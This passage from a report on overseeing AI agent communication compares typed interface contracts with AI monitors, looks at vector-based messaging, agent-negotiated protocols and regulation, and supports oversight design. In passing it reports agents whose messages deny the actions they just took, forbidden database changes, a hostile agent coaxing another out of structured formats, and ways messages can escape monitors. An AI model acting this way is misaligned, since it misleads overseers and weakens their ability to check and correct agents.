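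Verdicts can also change when a company updates the monitor's model. The two judges in Im's table disagreed about at least four of the same 11 episodes. A manufacturer that moved from the weaker to the stronger judge would see a sudden rise in reported violations and might wrongly conclude that its agents had got worse. It can limit this risk by keeping the old version for as long as the provider offers it, and by testing each new one on a stored set of labelled messages before switching. A rule on declared fields changes only when somebody edits the rule or the fields, and either edit leaves a record.

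A model's verdict is also hard to contest. If a program blocks the valve order because the total is above €5,000 and the approval field is empty, the supplier can check both facts. If a model blocks it as "likely to evade approval", the supplier can ask for reasons, but the model's explanation may not describe what produced the verdict. But a model can take new information into account during a dispute, while the program will block the order even if a flooded factory needs the valves urgently, unless someone wrote an exception for emergencies.

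### Exact checks have blind spots too

Defenders of AI monitors can reply that contracts also miss violations. A contract can accept an invented approval number, and an exact check can test the wrong thing. Im cites work by Rabinovich and colleagues, who found that 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data in the airline tasks broke the policy even though the database ended up correct, so a check on the final state missed all of them.

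Exact checks can also raise false alarms. When Xing Han Lù and colleagues compared automatic scoring with expert labels on 1,302 runs of web agents, the rule-based scoring undercounted the agents' successes, presumably because it rejected acceptable results that didn't have the expected form. A rule such as "Don't mislead the supplier" has no declared fields to check, unlike the €5,000 rule, and a program that searched for forbidden phrases would do worse than a model.

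Either kind of message can also carry content that its reader does not see.

The reply is therefore right that a contract can't replace a reader. But an overseer can list in advance what a field check will miss, because the check covers only the conditions someone wrote down, while finding out what a model misses requires testing.

### Messages without words

The argument for an AI monitor depends on agents exchanging text that it can read. A language model represents text internally as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. To write a message, the model has to reduce these vectors to one token at a time, and the receiving model turns the tokens back into vectors. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, accept that ordinary language helps human oversight but argue that this conversion loses information.

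A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, about 4,000 times as many, though a receiving model may not be able to use all of them.

Early results suggest one model can use some of another's internal state. In 2025, Tianyu Fu and colleagues passed one model's stored internal state directly to another. Accuracy was about 3% to 5% higher than when the models exchanged text, and the average response was twice as fast. Later that year, Jiaru Zou and colleagues had several agents collaborate through internal vectors on nine benchmarks. They reported up to 14.6% higher accuracy, 71% to 84% fewer output tokens, and answers about four times as fast. Companies that pay per token have good reason to want these savings.

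Both methods require access to the models' internals, and the first also requires a converter trained for each pair of models. Two companies that rent different models over the internet usually have neither, so their agents will probably keep sending the valve order in words for now. Agents inside one company are more likely to exchange vectors, and outside auditors already have less evidence to work with there.

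*What is neuralese?*, an online explainer, describes a similar idea for a single model's reasoning, in which a stream of numbers replaces written English. It points out that both people and less capable models can read the English version. Being readable by less capable models matters for oversight because a company may want to use an older, better-understood model as its monitor.

Researchers have made some progress in reading vectors. Adam Karvonen and colleagues, also in 2025, trained language models to answer questions in English about another model's internal state. In some tests, these models recovered information that didn't appear in the text. That could help an investigator, but their answers are inferences, and with vectors the investigator has no original sentence to check them against.

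A contract helps an overseer only if it requires named fields whose values mean something to people. If it required only "a list of 4,096 numbers", every message of that length would pass. Where agents exchange vectors, the manufacturer can still require anything with outside consequences, such as an order or a payment, to go through a typed call.

### Combining exact checks with an AI reader

The two methods have different weaknesses, so a company can use both. For the valve order, the combination might work like this:

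1. The order travels in declared fields, and the supplier refuses orders in any other form.
2. An ordinary program applies the €5,000 rule, looks up the approval number in the manufacturer's records, and blocks the order if either check fails.
3. A language model reads the remarks and the negotiation before the order, along with the typed fields, and flags anything suspicious for a person.
4. If the same kind of flag keeps turning out to be right, someone adds a field or a rule to cover it.

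The model should be able to stop an order but never release one that the program has blocked. Otherwise, a convincing sentence such as "The boss has signed this off" could take the place of an approval. According to Hennis, Microsoft's draft has a similar principle for its models, that messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default.

Giving the model less to read also reduces false alarms. If only 5% of the manufacturer's million messages a year contained free text, a model that wrongly flags 1% of what it reads would raise about 500 false alarms, which would take 17 hours to review. If it read every message, the false alarms would take more than 300 hours to review. The reduction would be smaller if the agents responded by moving more of their conversation into the remarks.

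The typed record also helps the reader. In 26.1% of the banking study's 287 episodes with a violation, both judges found that the agent's message denied the action it had just executed. Some of these agents wrote their list of actions and their message in a single structured reply. In several cases, the agent had already listed a withdrawal when it corrected its date calculation halfway through the message. An overseer who read only the messages would have believed that no withdrawal took place. The judges could detect the contradiction because they could compare the messages with the actions.

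Designers of AI tests already use parts of this arrangement. In *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice agents, an AI judge flags rule violations that no written criterion covers, but those flags don't count toward the score. Other systems have a model write the check instead of judging each message. Im describes one such system, GuardAgent, which turns a policy into code and then runs the code on another agent's actions. An overseer can inspect that code before relying on it.

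None of these directly compares the combination with each method alone. In the tests of ContrAgent, most of the attacks it missed involved no harmful tool call, which suggests that an AI monitor that reads the text would help with such attacks. Im's study also tested safeguards that act before a change to the database, by checking the evidence, asking the agent to correct a rejected change, or handing the case to a person. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes without these safeguards, and adding them did not significantly reduce that rate. In the episodes that Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because they worked from a summary of the evidence that left out facts such as the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A contract could make both facts required fields, so that a summary missing either one would fail validation before any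 safeguard relied on it.

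## What do contracts cost in flexibility, and can agents write their own?

Each required field in a contract gives a monitor something to check, but somebody has to write the contract, and the agents have to fit their requests into it. A language model might also reason less well when it has to answer in a fixed format. Researchers have measured this effect on reasoning much more often than the other drawbacks.

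### Does a schema make a model reason worse?

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave models the same problems in free text and in structured formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of arithmetic word problems in free text and 75% when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several names in JSON mode, the model always gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. Structure sometimes helped, as when Gemini 1.5 Flash chose more accurately among 49 medical diagnoses in JSON mode, perhaps because the format narrowed its options.

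Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024) that the comparison was unfair because the prompts differed. One of the structured prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool, mentioning JSON or listing any fields. With better prompts, Llama 3 8B did slightly better with an enforced structure than without one on all three reasoning tasks, for example 77% against 73% on the last-letter task. However, Kurt's company sells software for structured generation, and the four-point gap on that task's 150 questions is only six answers. He also found that one set of free-text answers scored 35% when a strict search pattern was used to extract them, 57% with a language model, and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. Free text therefore has a drawback too, because it leaves the reader to extract the answer.

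Later work distinguished between asking for a format in the prompt and enforcing it with constrained decoding. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with four formats on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. These are the average changes for six of the models, in percentage points:

| Model | Accuracy in free text | Format requested | Format also enforced |
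|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

All six open-weight models in the study lost accuracy, mostly because the prompt asked for a format, not because the format was enforced. Three newer closed models lost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. The large drop for GPT-5.4 nano came from formats other than JSON, where it sometimes filled the answer field with placeholder text. In JSON, the format that MCP and A2A use, its average accuracy rose slightly. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calls, where the format is part of a correct answer. A valve order is close to a function call, so its loss of accuracy could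 be smaller.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, explain why enforcement can even help. Hold the model's reasoning fixed, and let $P(y)$ be the probability that it then writes the correct answer $y$. At each step $t$ towards that answer, let $Z_t$ be the share of probability that the model gives to tokens the schema allows. Blocking the other tokens changes the probability of the correct answer to

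$$P_C(y) = \frac{P(y)}{\prod_t Z_t} \ge P(y).$$

Suppose the buying agent's model would write 400 with probability 0.80, "four hundred" with probability 0.15 and 4,000 with probability 0.05. If the schema allows only whole numbers, the probability of 400 rises to 0.80/0.85, or 94%, and the probability of 4,000 rises to about 6%.

The proof holds only if the schema permits the correct answer. If the right response to "stay under the usual limit" is to ask which limit, but the schema has no place for a question, the model must enter a number. A contract for orders therefore needs a valid way to ask or decline. Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with the prompt and format held constant, and found that enforcing the schema worked as well as or better than not enforcing it. Ruling out impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer to a task that called for four, improved results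 by up to 17.4%.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three open models. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with Qwen3-8B, 4.4 with gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 with Llama-3.1-8B. Because the results are so inconsistent, a company should test the model it plans to use, especially if the model is small. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that models with fewer than 3 billion parameters may produce a "wrong answer, valid schema".

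The effect can also disappear from one model generation to the next. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), forcing GPT-5.4-mini to call a tool with a fixed schema cut its median reasoning on one group of problems from about 5,000 tokens to about 800. Its overall score fell from 85.4 to 74.7. The same requirement made no detectable difference to a GPT-5.6 model.

One remedy is to let the model reason first and fill in the form afterwards. When Lee and colleagues had open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. The buying agent could work out the order in ordinary sentences, then copy five values into the contract's fields, so the contract need not restrict how it reasons.

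### Forms that are too large, or the wrong shape

The valve order has five fields, but some business forms have hundreds. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested six leading models of the time on extracting data from 35 documents, from résumés of about three pages to credit agreements averaging 137. With the schema in the prompt, 51% of replies were valid. With the providers' own tools for enforcing a schema, 37% were valid, partly because those tools rejected some schemas as too complex. All the providers rejected a 31-field schema for résumés. No model produced valid output for a 369-field schema for company filings, which took people eight hours per document to fill in. Enforcement helped in some cases, raising GPT-5.2's score on research papers from 6% to 51%. Newer models can probably handle larger forms, but a person checking the result would still have to read all 369 fields.

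A schema can also suit the task poorly. *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* had GPT-5.6 models solve problems in two steps, passing either a typed graph or prose from the first to the second. On puzzles about where objects stand, one of the models scored 83.1% with the graph and 70.6% with prose. On puzzles about family relationships, the same model scored 17.8% with the graph and 70.6% with prose. Even correct graphs raised accuracy to only 34%, so the main problem was how the method represented and used family relationships. Both steps ran on one model, but agents that pass typed messages to each other could have the same problem.

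Nobody seems to have published how many hours companies spend writing and updating schemas. Dropping the contract doesn't remove all of this work. Yuan and colleagues argue that when a protocol leaves meaning undefined, developers define it in prompts and wrapper code, which creates hidden maintenance work.

Contracts also make it harder to handle requests that nobody foresaw. Suppose the factory needs valves that the supplier has degreased for use with oxygen. The schema has no field for this, and a strict schema rejects an extra field called `cleaning`. The buying agent could stop and ask a person, which is safe but slow. It could leave the requirement out, which is dangerous. Or it could write "ball valve DN25, degreased for oxygen" in the `item` field, which might get the right valves but teaches the agent to put instructions where no monitor looks for them.

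### The communication trilemma

Marro, La Malfa and colleagues (2024), in *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models*, describe the underlying conflict as a trilemma. They want communication between agents to have three properties:

- Versatility: agents can exchange many kinds of messages.
- Efficiency: running the agents and sending the messages costs little.
- Portability: many different agents can adopt the protocol with little programming.

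Ordinary language is versatile and needs almost no programming, but every message requires a call to a language model. A fixed format for bank data is easy to adopt and takes little computation to process, but agents can use it only for banking. Ontologies can describe almost anything, but developers must program each agent to use the ontology. Marro and colleagues infer the trilemma from examples like these, but don't prove that no format could combine all three properties.

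Sander and colleagues apply the trilemma to the nine protocols in their taxonomy. They consider MCP efficient and portable because its schemas are rigid. They rate Agora and ANP as the most versatile but find their negotiation slow and costly, and they place A2A in between. They expect future systems to combine several protocols in layers.

Human oversight is not one of the three properties, so a protocol could score well on all three and still be hard for people to supervise. A protocol even counts as more portable if it requires less human effort, and Marro and colleagues hypothesise that networks of models can automate complex tasks "with nearly no human supervision".

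### How agents write a protocol in Agora

Agora is the answer that Marro and colleagues propose. Its agents use ordinary language for rare requests and structured messages for frequent ones, and they can write the structured protocols themselves. For the valves, it might work like this:

1. The buying agent sends its first orders in ordinary language, and a language model at the supplier interprets them.
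2. As the orders become frequent, the buying agent checks whether the supplier already supports a suitable protocol. If it doesn't, the two agents negotiate one.
3. They record the result in a protocol document, a plain-text description of everything an agent needs to follow the protocol.
4. A program calculates the document's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
5. Each later order includes the hash and a list of places to download the document. A receiver without a copy downloads one and checks that its hash matches.
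6. Either agent can have its model write a routine, which is ordinary code that handles these orders without calling the model again.
7. If a routine fails, the agents can go back to ordinary language.

An order would then look roughly like this, with a shortened hash:

```
{
  "protocolHash": "9f2c71...",
  "protocolSources": ["shared-library/valve-order"],
  "body": {
    "item": "ball valve DN25",
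    "quantity": 400,
    "unit_price": 14.00,
    "currency": "EUR",
    "approval_number": "A-2291"
  }
}
```

In the first demonstration, a tour company's agent asked another agent for weather forecasts. Negotiating the protocol and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in ordinary language cost $0.020 on average. The protocol therefore paid for itself by the third exchange, if we ignore the small cost of running the routines.

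The second demonstration had 100 agents, 85 of them assistants and 15 providing services such as taxis and restaurant meals. They ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and shared protocol documents through three databases. Handling 1,000 randomly generated queries cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with ordinary language alone. A few assistants sent most of the queries, which probably favoured Agora because its savings come from repetition. Models have become much cheaper since 2024, so the dollar saving per message would now be smaller.

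In one case, a restaurant's agent called a delivery service, which then consulted a traffic agent. Each agent used protocols agreed with its immediate neighbours, and none had information about the whole chain. Marro and colleagues present this as a success because a useful workflow emerged without anyone designing it. To audit the workflow, however, someone has to collect the records from all the agents, since no single agent can explain what happened.

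ANP adds a useful testing step. According to the *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025), the agents negotiate a protocol and generate code for it, then agree on test data and test the code together before using it. The two companies could then add their own test cases, such as one checking that an order for 400 valves does not arrive as an order for 400 boxes.

### A schema that revises itself

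*Structured Data Schema Interaction Protocol for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhou and Peng, 2026) proposes that one side publish the schema and then update it according to how others use it. Zhou and Peng work for Huawei and submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) as an individual draft, which has no formal standing as a standard. Version 00 is dated 22 June 2026 and expires on 24 December 2026.

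The buying agent first requests the supplier's schema for a given scenario, such as placing an order. The supplier's agent returns a list of keys, or fields, each with a name, a type, a description, and a marker showing whether it is compulsory. One key might look like this:

```
{
  "key_name": "quantity",
  "key_type": "integer",
  "required": true,
  "semantic_description": "Number of single valves, not boxes.
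      Example mapping: 'two boxes' -> 20."
}
```

The buying agent's model uses the descriptions to turn a person's request into values. The supplier's agent checks the message against the schema, carries out the order and returns a result. The supplier's software doesn't need to interpret ordinary language, so processing takes less computation and is more predictable.

Every schema must also include an optional text field called `other` for anything that doesn't fit elsewhere. The supplier's agent must not reject a message because it uses this field. In the oxygen valve example, the buying agent could write "degreased for oxygen" there, which solves the problem of the missing field. But the draft also recommends using `other` whenever the model isn't confident which field a phrase belongs in. A phrase such as "stay under the usual limit" would therefore probably end up in `other`, the one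 field that a simple program can't check. And since the supplier's agent doesn't have to interpret language, it could accept the order and ignore the limit.

The two parts of a message can conflict, as in one of Zhou and Peng's examples. A user asks for a photo to be retouched with bigger eyes, but the resulting message sets `eye_enlargement` to false and puts "increase eye size proportionally" in `other`. A monitor that read only the typed fields would conclude that the user didn't want bigger eyes.

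The draft treats repeated use of `other` as a sign that the schema needs a new field. The supplier's agent can group similar phrases, have a language model draft a field for them, and offer it to buyers as an update. Zhou and Peng suggest these settings, which suppliers can change:

| Stage | Condition |
|---|---|
| Propose a new field | Enough recent demand, with similar phrases from at least 5 client agents or 10 uses in a week |
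| Trial | 7 days, with at most 10 trial fields per scenario |
| Make the field permanent | Used in at least 15% of messages, matches the original request at least 80% of the time, and has the right type at least 90% of the time |
| Phase the field out | Use below 5%, matches below 60%, or correct types below 70% |

The 80% threshold is low for a purchasing department. If a supplier receives 10,000 orders and 15% use the new field, the field could become permanent even if 300 of those 1,500 orders misstated what the buyer wanted. The draft mentions that a language model or a "manual audit sampler" can judge whether the values match the requests, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a new field.

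An update can't delete a field from the original schema or change its type, which protects monitors from some unexpected changes. But it can revise a field's description, and validation wouldn't catch a change in `quantity` from counting single valves to counting boxes. Updates that affect sensitive fields, such as payment, require authentication and authorisation, but the draft doesn't require a person to give the authorisation.

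### What is a negotiated contract worth to an overseer?

A contract that agents write is usually better for an overseer than no contract. If the manufacturer keeps a copy of each protocol document, an auditor can use the hash to show which text applied to the order for 400 valves, even years later. Under the draft, a program can use the supplier's schema to find the quantity and price in every message, as it could with a schema written by people.

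An Agora protocol document is less useful for automatic checks, because it is plain text and doesn't have to contain a schema. Two agents can also read the same document and write different routines. If it defines `quantity` only as "the number ordered", one routine might count valves and the other boxes, and someone who saw that the document hashes matched could wrongly conclude that the agents meant the same thing.

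Agents may also leave out information an overseer needs. Two agents can trade using only an item, a quantity and a price, so a supplier can ship valves without the approval number an overseer would check. The buying agent has little reason to insist on that number unless someone instructs it to. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) describes a hostile agent that creates this kind of problem deliberately, by persuading another agent to switch from structured JSON to unstructured text, supposedly for compatibility. Agora returns to ordinary language after a failure, which would give such an agent an excuse to propose the switch.

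The number of changes also makes review difficult. If every supplier reached Zhou and Peng's suggested limit, a manufacturer with fifty suppliers could have as many as 500 trial fields to review at once in the ordering scenario alone. At ten minutes each, this would take about 83 hours, and the next batch could arrive a week later. The draft also allows suppliers to create separate updates for individual customers, so one customer's review may not help another.

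### Giving people a say again

The manufacturer could register every protocol its agents may use and enforce the list at its own gateway, without needing the supplier's cooperation:

```
on outgoing order(hash, body):
    if hash is not on the approved list:       hold for a person
    else if body does not fit the schema:      block
    else if body has text in "other":          hold for a person
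    else:                                      apply the purchasing rules
```

This assumes that each registered document includes a schema and that the hash covers the descriptions as well as the field names. A change from valves to boxes would then produce a new hash, and the gateway would hold the next order. The agents could still negotiate in ordinary language, but the gateway would have to block any order placed that way.

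People wouldn't have to approve every change. A program could confirm that a new version leaves the item, quantity, unit, price, currency and approval number unchanged. It could accept a new optional field for the delivery gate and send a revised description of `quantity` to the purchasing department. Someone would first have to decide which additions are harmless, since a new field for "payment terms" could matter as much as the price.

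Free-text fields also need limits. Under Zhou and Peng's draft, the supplier's agent must accept the `other` field, but the buying agent doesn't have to use it. The manufacturer can therefore forbid its agent to put quantities, prices or conditions there without breaking the protocol. For common requests, such as oxygen cleaning, it could ask the supplier to add a dedicated field.

Having a person approve each protocol reduces the savings that led agents to negotiate it. In the 100-agent demonstration, Agora saved about 2.9 cents per query. If reviewing one protocol costs $20, the agents must use it about 700 times to recover the expense. That is reasonable for a format shared by a whole industry, but if two companies would use the protocol only twice a month, it would be cheaper to have a person read the messages.

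No published study seems to have tested how well people vet contracts written by agents. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* reported in December 2025 that ways of enforcing minimum security standards during negotiations between agents "remain unexplored". *Relic* (2026) comes closest, with a system in which agents' proposals for working protocols must be reviewed and approved before they are registered. Amendments follow the same route, and auditors can still see the history of retired protocols.

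*Relic* calls those who approve a proposal "members". An overseer would want to know how well human members review proposals, such as how often a purchasing manager would notice that a new protocol had dropped the approval number. The system's main study used a "semi-automatic" setting, in which an eligible proposal that has waited at least 24 steps can go ahead without all its approvals. This prevents a deadlock, but if the steps take seconds, a protocol could take effect before the manager has opened it.

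## Should law or standards require machine-readable contracts?

The manufacturer can decide which protocols its own agents use, but it can't force fifty suppliers to publish a schema for valve orders. A government could, but the EU AI Act doesn't, and the leading bills in the US Congress mostly concern the companies that build the most powerful models.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The act's duties on logging and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm White & Case. Buying valves isn't on the list, so neither duty would normally apply to the valve order. Both would apply to an agent that ranks job applicants and sends its ranking to another agent that books interviews.

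The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It sets out what the logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in operation, but for most systems it specifies no fields or format. The exception, and the closest either article comes to a schema, is a short list for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise people from camera images. These systems must log when each use started and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result.

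The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The interface tools the article mentions connect a person to a machine, not one machine to another.

The act can also be read more broadly. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, counts content and decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments" as outputs. A message that causes another agent to book an interview would seem to qualify, and the overseer would then have to be able to interpret it. But a clear sentence could meet that requirement as well as a schema could, so even this reading doesn't make contracts compulsory.

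Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs will not be enough when the duty does apply. Companies typically record inputs, outputs, times, tool calls and errors, but many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what and who was supposed to check it. The paper proposes a minimum record of such interactions. In the valve order, an ordinary log would show that the buying agent sent a message at 10:42, but probably not that it took "the usual limit" to mean a €6,000 budget.

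### NIST and the bills in Congress

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, started an initiative on AI agents in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* commits NIST to supporting industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST is also collecting comments and holding listening sessions, but none of this work places obligations on companies.

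*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills on frontier AI, the most capable models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also allow the government to require "meaningful human oversight" at specified levels and would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

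These bills regulate models and their developers, not the messages a company's agents exchange. For example, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, would let an official set formats for the reports that developers publish or submit. It also deals with much larger risks than an unapproved order for €5,600 of valves, namely more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

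Bills about agents come closer to requiring machine-readable contracts. In June, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) announced a draft bill that would direct NIST to identify technical standards and open protocols for consumers' agents. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the draft would have the Federal Trade Commission write standard terms for delegation. NIST would find or develop ways to limit and revoke an agent's authority and to verify its actions in an audit. Certified companies would be presumed to comply unless others showed otherwise. A standard delegation term could plausibly include a spending limit, so the draft might eventually lead to something like the approval field in the valve order.

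*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes a House bill from Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler that would give NIST a year to write standards for agents. Most organisations could ignore the standards, but companies bidding for new federal contracts would come under pressure to comply. *Congress Is Building the Scaffolding* (Nair, 2026), an analysis on a site that appears to use AI writers, adds that the standards would cover machine-readable inventories of agents and tamper-proof logs. An inventory would help an overseer find the buying agent, but not check what it ordered.

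### Arguments for a mandate

One argument for a legal duty is that suppliers may not maintain schemas even when their customers would gain more than the schemas cost. Suppose that maintaining a schema costs the supplier €4,000 a year and saves each of its 100 customers €300 in checking orders. The customers gain €30,000 in total, but none would pay €4,000 to save €300, and the supplier has little reason to spend the money for their benefit. A legal duty would get the schema written. A very large customer might also get it written by refusing to buy without it, so the argument is strongest in markets with many small buyers.

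Auditors would also benefit from a common format. If 200 manufacturers each trade with 50 suppliers and every pair agrees on its own format, there are $200 \times 50 = 10{,}000$ formats. With a shared format, each company needs only one translation between its own records and the standard, or $200 + 50 = 250$ in total. NIST similarly warns that innovators may face a "fragmented ecosystem" without confidence that agents are reliable and can work together. But it proposes voluntary standards, which bring the same reduction once enough companies adopt them. A mandate mainly helps if companies would otherwise wait for each other to adopt the standard.

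Supporters of legislation also cite incidents that involve more than one company. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs defended the SAFE AI Act on the ground that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups cited incidents involving multiple agents that summer. They called for binding government safety standards and compulsory independent audits, because companies decide what to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

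Neither Jacobs nor the letter calls for contracts between agents, and contracts would do little to prevent hacking, because an agent that breaks into a supplier's system doesn't need to send a valid order. Records in a common format could still help investigators follow its actions from one company's system into the next. These incidents are therefore a better argument for requiring logs than for requiring schemas.

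### Arguments against

A law might fix the standard too early. The payments news site PYMNTS quotes a critic who complains that NIST is answering a fast-moving technology with more consultation. The critic also objects to the idea that standards can secure American dominance: "Standards don't create dominance: they follow it." Although the critic is complaining about slowness, this remark also counts against an early mandate. If standards normally follow the winning product, a legislature that acts before any product has won must pick one itself. Technical details also change quickly. MCP's option to copy selected values into headers, where a simple proxy can read them, arrived only in July 2026, so a law that froze the previous version would have left it out.

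The EU's postponement shows the risk of the opposite order, passing the law before the standards are ready. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says that one aim of the delay was to give companies access to the necessary standards before the high-risk duties began. White & Case notes that many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures are still being developed.

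Large companies may also gain from a mandate at the expense of small ones. If schemas and audits cost every supplier €20,000 a year, that is 0.2% of sales for a company with €10 million in revenue and 4% for one with €500,000. Large companies can also afford to send engineers to help write industry-led standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects to AI companies setting their own safety rules, and a similar objection would apply if a few platforms wrote the contract that all their competitors had to use. Lawmakers can reduce the cost, as the EU did when it simplified some documentation for smaller businesses, but every exemption leaves the manufacturer with more suppliers it can't check automatically.

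Companies might also comply only on paper. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests for Article 14, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A checklist for a contract mandate would include whether the supplier has published a schema, and the supplier could tick that box with `{ "type": "object" }`, which accepts any set of fields. In an experiment, the regulator would mix unapproved orders in with real ones and count how many the manufacturer's overseers stopped. This would be far more informative, but no regulator could afford to do it for every pair of companies.

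Even a good schema can push the important part of a message into free-text fields. For example, a supplier might accept typed orders while its customers' agents put the conditions in "remarks", or in the compulsory `other` field that Zhou and Peng propose. A regulator could ban free-text fields, but then a buying agent couldn't ask for valves degreased for oxygen if the schema had no field for that. This objection is a prediction, since no country seems to have required machine-readable contracts for AI agents.

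Governments have imposed machine-readable formats in other fields, though, and two American cases show how some of these arguments worked out in practice.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Regulators had to piece together records from many exchanges and brokers, and took almost five months to publish a full account. In July 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan a single record of orders in US shares and options, called the Consolidated Audit Trail.

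Brokers and exchanges must report every step in the life of an order, including each time someone routes, changes or cancels it, by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The technical specifications for these reports run to hundreds of pages, but they do not impose an interface contract on the messages that brokers send each other. Many of those messages use FIX, a format the industry developed for itself in the 1990s.

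The SEC approved the detailed plan in November 2016. The exchanges were due to start reporting a year later but started a year late, and then replaced the contractor building the system. Brokers began to report in June 2020, and full reporting of customer information came only in 2024, twelve years after the SEC adopted the rule.

The cost also grew. Planners had expected the central database to cost at most about $55 million a year to run, but by 2024 its annual budget was roughly $250 million. That excludes brokers' own spending, part of which replaced spending on older reporting systems. In 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for dividing the central costs between exchanges and brokers. Companies can keep disputing who should pay for a common record even after a mandate requires one.

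The data turned out fairly good because the system checks it. The plan allowed an initial error rate of up to 5%, gave firms a few days to correct mistakes, and aimed for less than 1% after correction. One check that is particularly relevant to agents compares reports from different firms. If a broker reports sending an order to another firm, the database looks for that firm's report of receiving it, and a missing or mismatched report counts as an error. If the manufacturer and the supplier had to file reports in the same way, and one reported 400 valves and the other 4,000, a program would flag the difference the next morning, even if their agents had agreed the order in free text.

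Regulators use the database. SEC staff drew on it for their 2021 report on the surge in GameStop shares. In December 2022, the SEC charged two men over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, saying that one had tipped off the other about his own employer's upcoming trades. It credited the database with helping to uncover the scheme. Critics worried about storing so much personal information in one place, and the SEC responded in February 2025 by dropping the requirement to report individuals' names, addresses and years of birth.

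This experience supports both the argument that overseers need a common format across companies and the critics' fears about delay and expense. A similar system for agents could well be harder to build, because share orders have few essential terms and brokers had already used electronic formats for decades, whereas agents do tasks as varied as ordering valves, booking interviews and rewriting software.

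### The rule on health-data interfaces

US health officials tried a vague mandate before a precise one. In October 2015, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required certified medical-record software to give other programs access to patients' data, but let each vendor choose the format, so an app written for one vendor's interface might not work with another's. In March 2020, ONC named a format, Release 4 of FHIR, and specified which data the interface had to provide, such as medicines, allergies and test results.

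The interface rollout was quick compared with the audit trail's. ONC gave vendors until May 2022, then extended the deadline to the end of that year because of the pandemic. In ONC's survey, about two-thirds of American hospitals reported that by 2022 patients could use apps to get their data through a FHIR interface. The government had expected the whole rule, which included the interface, to cost roughly one to two billion dollars in its first year.

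Timing probably explains much of the difference. Developers had been working on FHIR since 2011, and several large vendors had already built interfaces using it. Its maintainers first promised to keep parts of it stable in the release of late 2018, and ONC made that release compulsory little more than a year later. If A2A took the same nine years to go from first version to mandate, it would become compulsory in 2034. Agent protocols may mature faster, since AI now does much of the programming. ONC also created a procedure that lets vendors move to newer approved versions without waiting for another regulation, which partly addresses the objection that a mandate would freeze the standard.

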